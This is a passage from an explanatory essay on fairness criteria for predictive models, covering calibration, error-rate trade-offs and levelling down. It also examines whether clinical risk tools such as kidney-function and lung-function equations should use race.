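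The conflict therefore disappears when the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only when the data come close to one of these cases. A model that flags people can be a partial exception. If it never flags anyone wrongly, its false positive rate is zero in every group. But if it misses 30% of reoffenders in each group and the base rates differ, the people it does not flag will still carry different risks in each group.

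Better prediction makes the conflict less severe. If PPV rose to 90% and the false negative rate fell to 10%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 4%. The first group's rate would still be more than twice the second's, but far fewer people would be affected.

### Scores that mean the same thing

Some philosophers respond that fairness does not require all of these statistics to be equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven proposed criteria and argues that only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The model uses the labeled chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No model could predict better, and this one ignores the rooms, so Hedden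 considers it perfectly fair.

Room A contains 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B contains 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the positive predictive value is 75% in A and 60% in B. The base rates are equal, so these differences arise because the coins in room B are closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. The model satisfies calibration but fails the other ten of the eleven criteria.

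Hedden also gives a direct argument for calibration. If a score of 70% meant a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, the same score would be evidence of different risks in the two groups. A judge who detained everyone with that score would in effect apply a lower risk threshold to the second group.

The coin example shows that unequal error rates do not prove that a model is unfair, but they may still be harmful in a courtroom. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and the information a model has about them. Calibration is not enough to make a model fair. A lender could give every applicant the average repayment rate for their neighbourhood. The scores would be calibrated within each neighbourhood, even though the lender had ignored everything else about the applicants.

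Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot deliver what its defenders promise, because everyone belongs to many groups. In one example, a model is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a score of 8, which is supposed to mean a risk of 80%, but her risk depends on which group one compares her with.

| Emily's comparison group, among people with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
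|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is not obvious which frequency gives that person's probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. If we say that Emily's score means the same as a Black man's because the model is calibrated by race, we assume that race is the right group to use. Calibrating the model for more groups helps, but only a perfect model can be calibrated for every group, because for any other model one could define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong.

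Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, are more optimistic. They agree that statistics cannot settle the probability for a single individual, but argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people at once. Hu's objection still defeats the claim that calibration by race guarantees Emily a score with a fixed meaning, but calibration remains useful as a check. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for one race and 60% for another, some people with the same score have different risks, and the developer has a fault to investigate.

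### Scores that follow base rates

Eva proposes a less demanding standard, base rate tracking. As Eva restates it in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), the difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend, their average scores should differ by 20 percentage points. The idea is that a model may treat groups differently only to the extent that a relevant difference between them justifies it.

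Hu discusses a car insurance example that Eva uses to argue that calibration is unnecessary. Among drivers with a risk score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for younger drivers and 2.5% for older ones, so the score overstates risk more for older drivers. At a score of 10%, the error favours older drivers, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the model does not systematically favour either age group. Hu replies that an older driver with the lower score gains nothing from the favourable treatment of other older drivers.

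Average scores can also match the base rate when the individual scores are badly wrong. Suppose five of ten defendants will reoffend, and a model gives those five a risk of 20% and the other five a risk of 80%. The average risk is 50%, the same as the base rate. Base rate tracking is therefore more plausible as one requirement among several than as a full account of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is a requirement at all. Airports scan everybody's bags, although passengers pose different risks, and many people consider this fairer than searching only the riskier passengers.

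Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the weaker standard also conflicts with equal error rates. In the notation used above, if *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the difference between the groups' average scores is (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*x* − *y*). This can equal *p*₁ − *p*₂ only if *x* − *y* = 1, which again requires perfect prediction.

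### Equal weight for each group's errors

Hellman argues that calibration and PPV concern what to believe on the basis of a score, whereas fairness usually concerns what people do with it. One of Hellman's examples is an exam taken by 100 women and 100 men. Among students who get an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men are well prepared, and a C is also about equally reliable for both groups. But 60 of the 66 well-prepared women get an A, compared with only 16 of the 38 well-prepared men. A well-prepared man who gets a C has reason to question the exam, even if Cs are reliable on average.

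Hellman argues that fairness depends on whether an institution strikes the same balance between false positives and false negatives for each group. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that followed this rule for white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not would be unfair. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, the false positive rate was higher than the false negative rate among Black defendants and lower among white defendants.

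Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether the model perpetuates past injustice. She does not treat it as proof of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on how strong the evidence is against people in each group. For example, if police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release nearly all of them.

The choice of ratio also affects whether the groups look equal. In the table of 2,000 defendants, the ratio of the two error rates is 1 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. But the ratio of the number of false positives to the number of false negatives is 1 in both groups, with 150 of each in the first and 90 of each in the second.

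Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates does not measure anything about fairness. A defendant whom a calibrated model wrongly flags can complain about the mistake, but in Long's view, a higher false positive rate in the defendant's group does not show that belonging to that group raised the defendant's risk of error. Fairness requires decision-makers to weigh the risks and harms of errors equally, which can require different thresholds when a mistake harms one group more.

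The rule for the courthouse usher illustrates this. Suppose wrongly detaining someone does as much harm as correctly detaining someone does good. A court should then detain people whose risk is above 50%. If people in another group usually lose their jobs when detained, and wrongly detaining them therefore does twice as much harm, their threshold should be 67%. Hellman believes American law forbids separate thresholds for each race. A court could avoid that problem by asking each defendant about their job, which would also be more accurate than inferring the answer from their group.

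In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that a decision-maker is fair if they are equally concerned about the plight of people in each group, whatever the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal concern. Their account explains why people resent an institution that seems indifferent to its mistakes about them. The account is harder to apply when hundreds of people build, buy and use a model, because their concerns may differ and perhaps none of them chose the balance of errors.

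Scholars also disagree about whose interests to count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would include people whom the model never scores. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so detaining more Black defendants might protect Black victims. Hellman replies that benefits to other members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to the people scored. If an exam gives well-prepared men Cs, less prepared men who did not take it may face less competition for jobs, but this does not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

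In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) doubt that the answer is the same for every use of a model. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which involves treating members of a socially important group worse than others. Miscalibrated scores are unfair in this sense when they leave one group worse off, as in their example of a recommendation system. In another example, the scores are miscalibrated but not unfair, because equal error rates leave neither group at a disadvantage.

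### Changing the decision instead of the statistic

Green argues that searching for the right statistic is the wrong starting point, because it means judging one decision in isolation, an approach Green calls formal algorithmic fairness. Similarly, a college that ignores the quality of applicants' schools can treat those with the same grades alike and still reproduce racial inequality in schooling.

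Green instead proposes substantive algorithmic fairness, which means judging a model by whether using it reduces social hierarchy. Reformers can work on the conditions that produce different base rates, and they can reduce the harm that unfavorable decisions cause. The first strategy could work because, under the formula, the conflict disappears when base rates are equal. The second leaves the conflict in place but makes it less harmful, for example when a high-risk score leads to housing assistance instead of prison.

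This is a better guide for a legislature than for a judge with a full day of bail hearings. The judge cannot equalise schools or create a housing program, and releasing or detaining everyone would also have unequal effects. Hedden agrees with Green that when a model's effects are unjust, the best remedy may be to change social conditions or how institutions use the scores. But Hedden thinks the model itself can be fair even in an unjust setting, whereas Green does not think anyone can judge its fairness apart from that setting.

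### When unequal accuracy is unjust

The coin model was less accurate in room B, but nobody there had a complaint, because no one could have predicted better. The philosophers Lazar and Stone also take into account whether a model could be improved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and its developers could improve it for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged one. They find the difference especially troubling when it results from past injustice, because using the model then reinforces that injustice.

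Whether an improvement is possible depends partly on whether the gap comes from too few records or from less informative measurements. "Unreasonably" also leaves room for judgment. The hospital screening model, for example, was right for 95% of the 9,000 patients in group A and 60% of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose a new version would raise accuracy in B to 75% but lower it in A to 93%. Group B would gain 150 correct results and group A would lose 180, so overall accuracy would fall slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. A developer who cared only about the average would reject the new version. But if group B is disadvantaged and it is reasonable to accept a two-point drop in group A for this gain, keeping the old version is unfair under Lazar and Stone's condition.

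The condition does not cover groups that are not disadvantaged. Men in general are not an oppressed group, but a man with breast cancer may get a poor prediction because the developers had data only on women. He can still complain that the prediction is not good enough to guide his treatment, without comparing himself with women.

### Levelling down

The hospital could also close the gap by making the model worse for group A until it was right for only 60% of patients in each group. That would remove 3,150 correct results from group A and add none to group B. The objection to this kind of change, known as levelling down, is that harming some people and helping nobody cannot be an improvement just because it makes people more equal.

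Derek Parfit's Priority View avoids this result. On this view, benefits to worse-off people matter more than equal benefits to others, but not infinitely more. Suppose a correct result in group B counts twice as much as one in group A. The new version's 150 extra correct results in B then count as 300, which outweighs the 180 lost in A but would not outweigh a loss of 360. No weight can justify levelling down, because group B gains nothing from it.

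Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin can answer that equality has some value of its own, even if other values usually outweigh it, but that is a weak reason to give patients worse diagnoses. The objection to levelling down is also weaker when people compete, because somebody may gain. If a model ranks applicants for ten jobs, less accurate predictions for one group can lead to offers for people in another. Whether the employer should accept that loss of accuracy then depends on who gets the jobs and why.

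### Releasing a model only for the groups it serves well

If a hospital's model fails one group, the hospital need not make the model worse for the others. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) describe three options for developers: delay the model until it works for everyone, release it for everyone immediately, or release it only for the groups it serves well. They call the last option selective deployment and defend it in some cases.

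Vandersluis and Savulescu's easier case is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how breast cancer patients will do under different treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and excluded men. About one man has breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and hormonal and other differences make it unsafe to apply women's results to men. Including men could have led to bad treatment choices for them and might have made the predictions worse for women. Waiting for enough data on men would have withheld help from a very large number of women. Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that excluding men was right because it left men no worse off than before.

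Melanoma is a harder case because the smaller group of patients, people with dark skin, has also suffered historic injustice, including in medical research. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned people have melanoma for every dark-skinned person who does. Google trained the skin-disease model behind its DermAssist app on 16,530 samples, of which only 46, spread across 26 conditions, showed the darkest skin type. The validation set had one such sample among 4,146. Google said it gathered more data before releasing the app in Europe in 2021 to people of all skin tones, but it has published no figures on how well the app works in practice.

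Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore base their recommendation on whether the app does dark-skinned users more good than harm. It may help them overall if it gives them many false alarms but also gets more of them to a specialist in time. In that case, they think Google should offer it to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. If it does dark-skinned users more harm than good, they see a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned users while Google urgently collects better data. They distinguish this from turning dark-skinned patients away from an emergency room, because a hospital can admit those patients by changing a policy, while a model that works for them can't be built immediately without the necessary data. They admit that the contrast is imperfect, since the data may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to collect them. Google also has far more money to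 collect data than the Cambridge researchers had.

Critics can object that selective deployment gives new benefits first to people who are already better off. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that refusing to help light-skinned patients would be levelling down. They would instead give dark-skinned patients priority through easier access to doctors, better training for those doctors, and faster data collection. Developers should also tell the excluded patients why they cannot use the model and when they can expect that to change.

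The reply holds only if the excluded group's care stays at least as good as before. If a health service cut its dermatology staff because most patients now used the app, dark-skinned patients would get a weaker service even though the app never misdiagnosed them. Selective deployment also weakens the incentive to build a model for everyone, since a company can sell a version for the majority and promise one for everyone else later. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to require a scientific reason for each exclusion and to check that developers carry out their plans to end it. For very rare conditions, they accept that developers may never build a suitable model.

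Selective deployment also requires a reliable way to tell whom to exclude. Sex and skin tone are fairly easy to record, but a breast cancer model may also work poorly for very young women or trans women, and some of the groups it fails may not match any familiar category. Software that detects unusual cases could help in principle, though Vandersluis and Savulescu cite doubts about its reliability. If developers cannot protect the people a model would harm, Vandersluis and Savulescu recommend delaying it for everyone until it works reasonably well for those people too.

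## Whether a medical risk model should use race or ethnicity

Developers can sometimes improve a model that works poorly for one group by including each patient's group as an input. For decades, doctors have used race-based formulas to estimate kidney function, interpret breathing tests and predict disease. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from such tools. Deciding whether to use race is difficult because a formula that includes it can fit the data well and still leave a group's illness untreated, while removing it can make predictions worse for the patients the change was meant to help.

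### How a race term works

Suppose patients of a certain age, blood pressure and cholesterol level have a 12% risk of heart disease if they belong to group A and 18% if they belong to group B. One in five of these patients is in group B. A model without race must give them all the same score, and the best single score is the average:

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 18% = 13.2%

This score is calibrated for patients as a whole, but is 1.2 points too high for group A and 4.8 points too low for group B. A race term lets the model give each group its own score.

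In many risk models, the race term multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A race term of 1.38 would raise a 10% risk to about 13%. A model can also weight another input differently by race, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a family history of cancer might raise the score more in one group than in the other.

A race term can improve predictions even if race has no biological effect on the disease. People of different races may differ on average in income, diet, exposure to pollution, experience of racism or access to care, and the term picks up whatever part of these differences the other inputs leave out.

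### A multiplier for kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size. To measure it directly, doctors must infuse a chemical and track how quickly it leaves the body in urine. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues (2021), in *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR*, give one widely used formula, the MDRD equation. With creatinine *C* in milligrams per decilitre, it is

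$$\text{eGFR} = 175 \times C^{-1.154} \times \text{age}^{-0.203} \times 0.742\ (\text{if female}) \times 1.212\ (\text{if Black}).$$

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 has an estimated GFR of 18, or 22 if the clinic records him as Black. In the United States, patients with advanced kidney disease can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls below 20, so the race multiplier would keep the Black man from starting until his kidneys got worse. A later formula, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, used a smaller multiplier of 1.159.

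The multiplier had a statistical defence because Black patients in American studies had higher creatinine levels on average than white patients with the same kidney function. A formula without race would therefore underestimate Black patients' kidney function. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the original formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same directly measured GFR. This is the usual argument for calibration within groups.

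The usual explanation for the higher creatinine was that Black people have more muscle, but Yap and colleagues point out that the developers had not measured muscle mass. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, only 187 of the 1,628 patients in the study behind the MDRD equation were Black, and staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour.

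The multiplier also worked badly for Black people outside the United States. Yap and colleagues cite a study of 100 Black South Africans in which the formula overestimated GFR by a median of 13.1 with the multiplier and 1.9 without it. Those patients weighed about 70 kg on average, compared with 80 kg in the original study. Another study, of Europeans of West African origin, found a multiplier of 1.08. The 1.212 multiplier therefore seems to describe a particular sample of Black Americans. It is also unclear whether a doctor should apply it to a man with one Black parent, whose estimate is 22 if he is recorded as Black and 18 if he is not.

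### What happened when the multiplier went

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, which researchers had refitted without race.

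Deleting the 1.159 multiplier from the 2009 equation would lower every Black patient's estimate by 14% and leave everyone else's unchanged. Refitting the equation instead spreads the error over both groups. The new equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black patients and overestimate it slightly in others.

*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* calculates the new equation's effect on American adults. The share with an estimated GFR below 60, the level at which doctors usually begin to suspect chronic kidney disease, rises from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black adults and falls from 7.5% to 5.9% among others. More than five million adults change disease stage. Williams objects that the equation is projected to remove a kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Some of them may miss treatment they need.

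The clearest benefit so far is in kidney transplants. US transplant programs have had to use race-neutral estimates for new candidates since 2022, and in 2023 they also had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time by June 2025. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. Moving some candidates up the list moves others down, but here the change corrected an earlier disadvantage.

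In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible Black patients had their waiting time corrected. Another 104 did not have the old laboratory records they needed to prove their case.

A lower estimate can also do harm, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys work poorly. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation using records of 340 Black patients from early cancer drug trials. Deleting the race term from the 2009 equation meant that 61% to 163% more patients would be ineligible for a drug or need a different dose, depending on the drug. The change protects these patients from toxic doses if the lower estimates are correct, but if the estimates are too low, patients get too little treatment or lose a place in a trial. A new diagnosis of kidney disease can also stop someone from donating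 a kidney to a relative.

The effect is much smaller for some common drugs. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that at one diabetes clinic, 8.02% of Black patients could not take metformin under the 2009 equation, compared with 8.36% under the new, refitted one. Refitting the equation lowers estimates less than simply deleting the race term.

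Testing for cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, avoids much of this problem. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of formulas that use both substances and found the same average error, −1.8, in Black and non-Black participants, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found that two newer formulas based on creatinine alone were less accurate for Black patients than for white ones. It found no evidence of such a gap for any formula that included cystatin C.

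### Lung function and the meaning of "normal"

Doctors test the lungs with a spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. They compare the result with a reference range for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the range also depended on race.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the mid-nineteenth century. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, reported that enslaved Black Americans had 20% lower lung function than free white Americans and concluded that they were biologically suited to slavery. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller criticised such reasoning, but the belief in innate differences survived. In 1974, a study of asbestos workers found a 13% gap in lung function between Black and white men without properly accounting for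 their social and environmental circumstances. A version of that figure ended up in spirometer software around the world.

An accurate reference range can still conceal the effects of deprivation. Suppose healthy men of a certain age and height have an average lung capacity of 4 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Doctors usually consider a result abnormal if it is in the lowest 5%, which here means below 3.18 litres. Now suppose polluted air and poor childhood nutrition have reduced the capacity of every man in group B by half a litre. A separate range for group B would have an average of 3.5 litres and a lower limit of 2.68 litres.

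A man in group B with a lung capacity of 3 litres is normal by his own group's range but abnormal by the range for unexposed men. His group's range is accurate, since exactly 5% of its members fall below the limit. But it would still flag 5% of them however polluted the air became, because the limit falls as the group's lung capacity falls. By the unexposed men's range, about 26% of group B have abnormal results.

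A separate range would be appropriate if the difference in lung capacity between the groups were harmless. Doctors can check this by seeing whether people from different groups with the same lung capacity have the same health later on. Evidence cited in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) favours a single range. It suggests that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race, and that race-adjusted ranges do not predict clinical events any better.

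In 2023, the American and European professional societies for lung medicine endorsed a race-neutral reference range, which averages lung function across racial groups. Vyas and colleagues applied the old and new ranges to patients tested at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. Of 988 Black patients, 19.2% had a result change from normal to abnormal on at least one of two measures. Of 22,297 white patients, 15.0% had a result change from abnormal to normal.

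The researchers then looked at whether the newly abnormal patients got worse faster. The amount of air these Black patients could breathe out in one second fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients who were normal under both ranges and 1.89% for those abnormal under both. This is consistent with the old range having missed real disease. However, only 110 Black patients changed category on this measure, the differences were not statistically significant, and the other measure showed no such pattern. This evidence is too weak to support the study's conclusion that the new categories are accurate.

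The new range helps some Black patients and harms others. According to estimates Horsfall and colleagues collected, the number of Black adults eligible for compensation for damaged lungs would double, while the number of eligible white adults would fall by a quarter. More Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the surgeons would refer 79% of Black lung cancer patients for surgery under the old range but only 53% under the new one, presumably because the new range makes the patients' lungs look weaker and an operation riskier.

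A surgeon should not return to the old range to avoid that result. If a patient with 3 litres of lung capacity can survive the operation, the cutoff for surgery is too strict, including for white patients with 3 litres.

### Predicting whether cancer will return

The evidence for using race is stronger in models that predict what will happen to a patient than in kidney and lung equations, which describe the patient's current condition. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

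A model without race was almost perfectly calibrated overall, with a calibration slope of 1.00, but its slope among Black patients was 1.51. A slope above 1 means that real risks vary more than the predictions do, so the model overstates low risks and understates high ones. Adding race lowered the slope among Black patients to 1.09.

The researchers also examined what would happen if doctors closely monitored everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. They chose a low threshold because missing a returning cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The table shows the share of recurrences each model would miss and its net benefit. Net benefit rises with each recurrence found and falls with each false alarm, and a perfect model scores 100%.

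| Patients | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race | Net benefit of monitoring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 65.4% | 64.6% | 59.8% |

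Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, and the missed recurrences support this. But the overall share of missed recurrences hardly changed. Including race mostly meant that the model missed fewer recurrences in minority patients and more in white patients, and it widened the gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit fell slightly overall and for Black patients, even though the model's calibration improved for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have been better than using either model. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small. For example, about 60 Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence.

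When the researchers let race change the effect of every other input, calibration worsened overall and became especially poor for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, probably because the model had too few records to estimate so many separate effects.

Adding race to a model can also cause it to find fewer cases in some groups. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that a model with race was better calibrated for every group than one without it. The model with race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced breast cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who did.

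### When one group's records are less reliable

A race term can also compensate for poor data. People whose relatives have had bowel cancer are at higher risk, but doctors may not ask every patient about family history, and some patients do not know it. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) investigated this problem in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, which studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of bowel cancer than white participants, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9%, compared with 8.4%) and more did not know their family history (7.2%, compared with 4.4%).

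A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98). The researchers then built one model without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history vary by race. The table gives the odds under each model relative to a participant with no reported family history. In the model with race, this reference participant is white.

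| Model and participant | No family history reported | Family history reported |
|---|---|---|
| Without race, everyone | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| With race, white | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| With race, Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The model without race gives family history too little weight for white participants and too much for Black participants, and it predicts a lower risk for Black participants with no reported history than the data suggest. When race was included, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, which could give more Black patients access to screening. Including race barely improved how well the model ranked Black participants by risk, with the AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

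Zink and colleagues attribute the difference partly to missing family histories, but missing histories alone would not have such a large effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have an affected relative and a 2% risk of cancer, while the other 9,000 have a 1% risk. If half the family histories go unrecorded at random, the 500 people with a recorded history still have a 2% risk and the other 9,500 have a risk of 1.05%, so a recorded history is almost as informative as before. Many mistaken reports, or some other cause, would be needed to make it useless. The researchers acknowledge that other effects may contribute, and their result persisted after they adjusted for income, education and insurance. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* also found that family history helped to predict bowel growths for white but not Black patients, though that finding does not explain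 the difference.

When the model includes race, a Black patient who knows for certain that a parent had bowel cancer gets a lower score than a white patient who reports the same thing, because other Black patients' reports were less informative. Better interviews would help that patient in a way a race term cannot.

### Better predictions can lead to few different decisions

Most of the studies so far compare predictions rather than the decisions that affect patients. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, examined how often race would change a decision and how much the change would matter. They started with established models that use race to predict the risk of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. To remove race, they calculated each person's risk as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaged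 the results, weighting each group by its share of people with the same other characteristics.

Assuming the original models were right, the scores without race were substantially miscalibrated. They understated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, for example, and overstated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet with or without race in the model, 98% of people would get the same recommendation for heart disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer.

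The explanation lies in the decision threshold. Doctors recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk of heart disease is above 7.5%. If that threshold is well chosen, the expected benefit of treatment at a risk of exactly 7.5% equals its costs and side effects, so it makes no difference whether the person takes the drug. Let the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease be 1, and let the cost of treating anyone be *c*. The expected gain from treating a person with risk *r* is then

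*r*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *r*)*c* = *r* − *c*.

The gain is zero at the threshold, so *c* is 0.075. The table applies this to four invented patients, assuming the score with race is correct.

| Risk with race | Risk without race | Decision with race | Decision without race | Gain from using race, per 10,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | Treat | Treat | 0 |
| 8.5% | 7% | Treat | Do not treat | 100 |
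| 7% | 8% | Do not treat | Treat | 50 |
| 3% | 5% | Do not treat | Do not treat | 0 |

The largest error, in the first row, does not change the decision because both scores are well above the 7.5% threshold. An error changes the decision only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and then the true risk is usually close to the threshold, so the wrong decision does little harm. If 2% of all patients resembled the one in the second row and race changed no one else's decision, using race would gain 2 units per 10,000 patients.

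Coots and colleagues found that adding race produced a gain of about that size for heart disease, 2.0 per 10,000 people. For that disease, using the model without race gained 388 per 10,000 over treating nobody. Adding race gained 0.49 per 10,000 for breast cancer and 1.76 for lung cancer, and no racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. In a population of 100 million, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 would still be equivalent to giving treatment to 20,000 people who needed it, at no cost.

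Including race in the model can matter much more when treatment is rationed. Suppose a shortage limits statins to people with scores above 12%. A patient with a true risk of 14% but a score of 11% from the model without race goes untreated and loses an expected benefit of 0.14 − 0.075 = 0.065. That is more than six times the loss in the second row of the table, because the cutoff now depends on supply, not on whether treatment is worthwhile. With a 12% cutoff, Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would gain about 80 per 10,000 among Black patients, on top of 533 from the model without race.

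These results depend on the original models being right about each group's risk. If the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the disease, including race can make treatment decisions worse. Suppose 10% of people in both groups develop a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group A and only 60% in group B. The recorded rates are then 9% and 6%. If group B is a fifth of the population, a model without race predicts a risk of 8.4% for everyone, so everyone qualifies for treatment at a threshold of 7.5%. A model with race fits the records better, but it predicts a risk of 6% for group B, so no one in that group qualifies.

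Coots and colleagues also assume that treatment helps every group equally. They remove race by averaging, but a developer could instead train a new model that replaces race with other inputs, as the American Heart Association did for its recent heart disease equations.

### When using race is defensible

Whether a race term helps patients depends first on what race stands in for. In the old reference range for lung function, race partly stood in for bad air and poverty, so adjusting for it made their effects on the lungs look normal. In the bowel cancer models, race stood in for risks that the other inputs missed, so leaving it out underestimated some patients' risk. If outcomes are recorded equally well across races, a developer can distinguish these situations by checking whether patients of different races with the same measurements later have the same outcomes. If they do, the adjustment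 has no medical purpose, but if they do not, the developer still has to find out why.

Whether to use race also depends on the decision the model informs. When a doctor and patient are deciding whether to start a statin, the expected gain from using race is small. A modest harm could outweigh it, such as encouraging the belief that races are biologically distinct or making a patient distrust the clinic. When treatment is scarce, using race can improve decisions much more, but it may also deny someone treatment. That person can object much as the women of Los Angeles did to their pension charges, especially if the hospital could have collected better evidence. Khor and colleagues describe the underlying disagreement as one between fairness in treatment, which offers the same care to patients with the same clinical characteristics, and fairness in outcome, which gives more help to disadvantaged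 groups so that they can be equally healthy.

In 2024, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical context, according to Horsfall and colleagues. A separate panel of 14 experts and stakeholders warned against removing race without first studying the effects.

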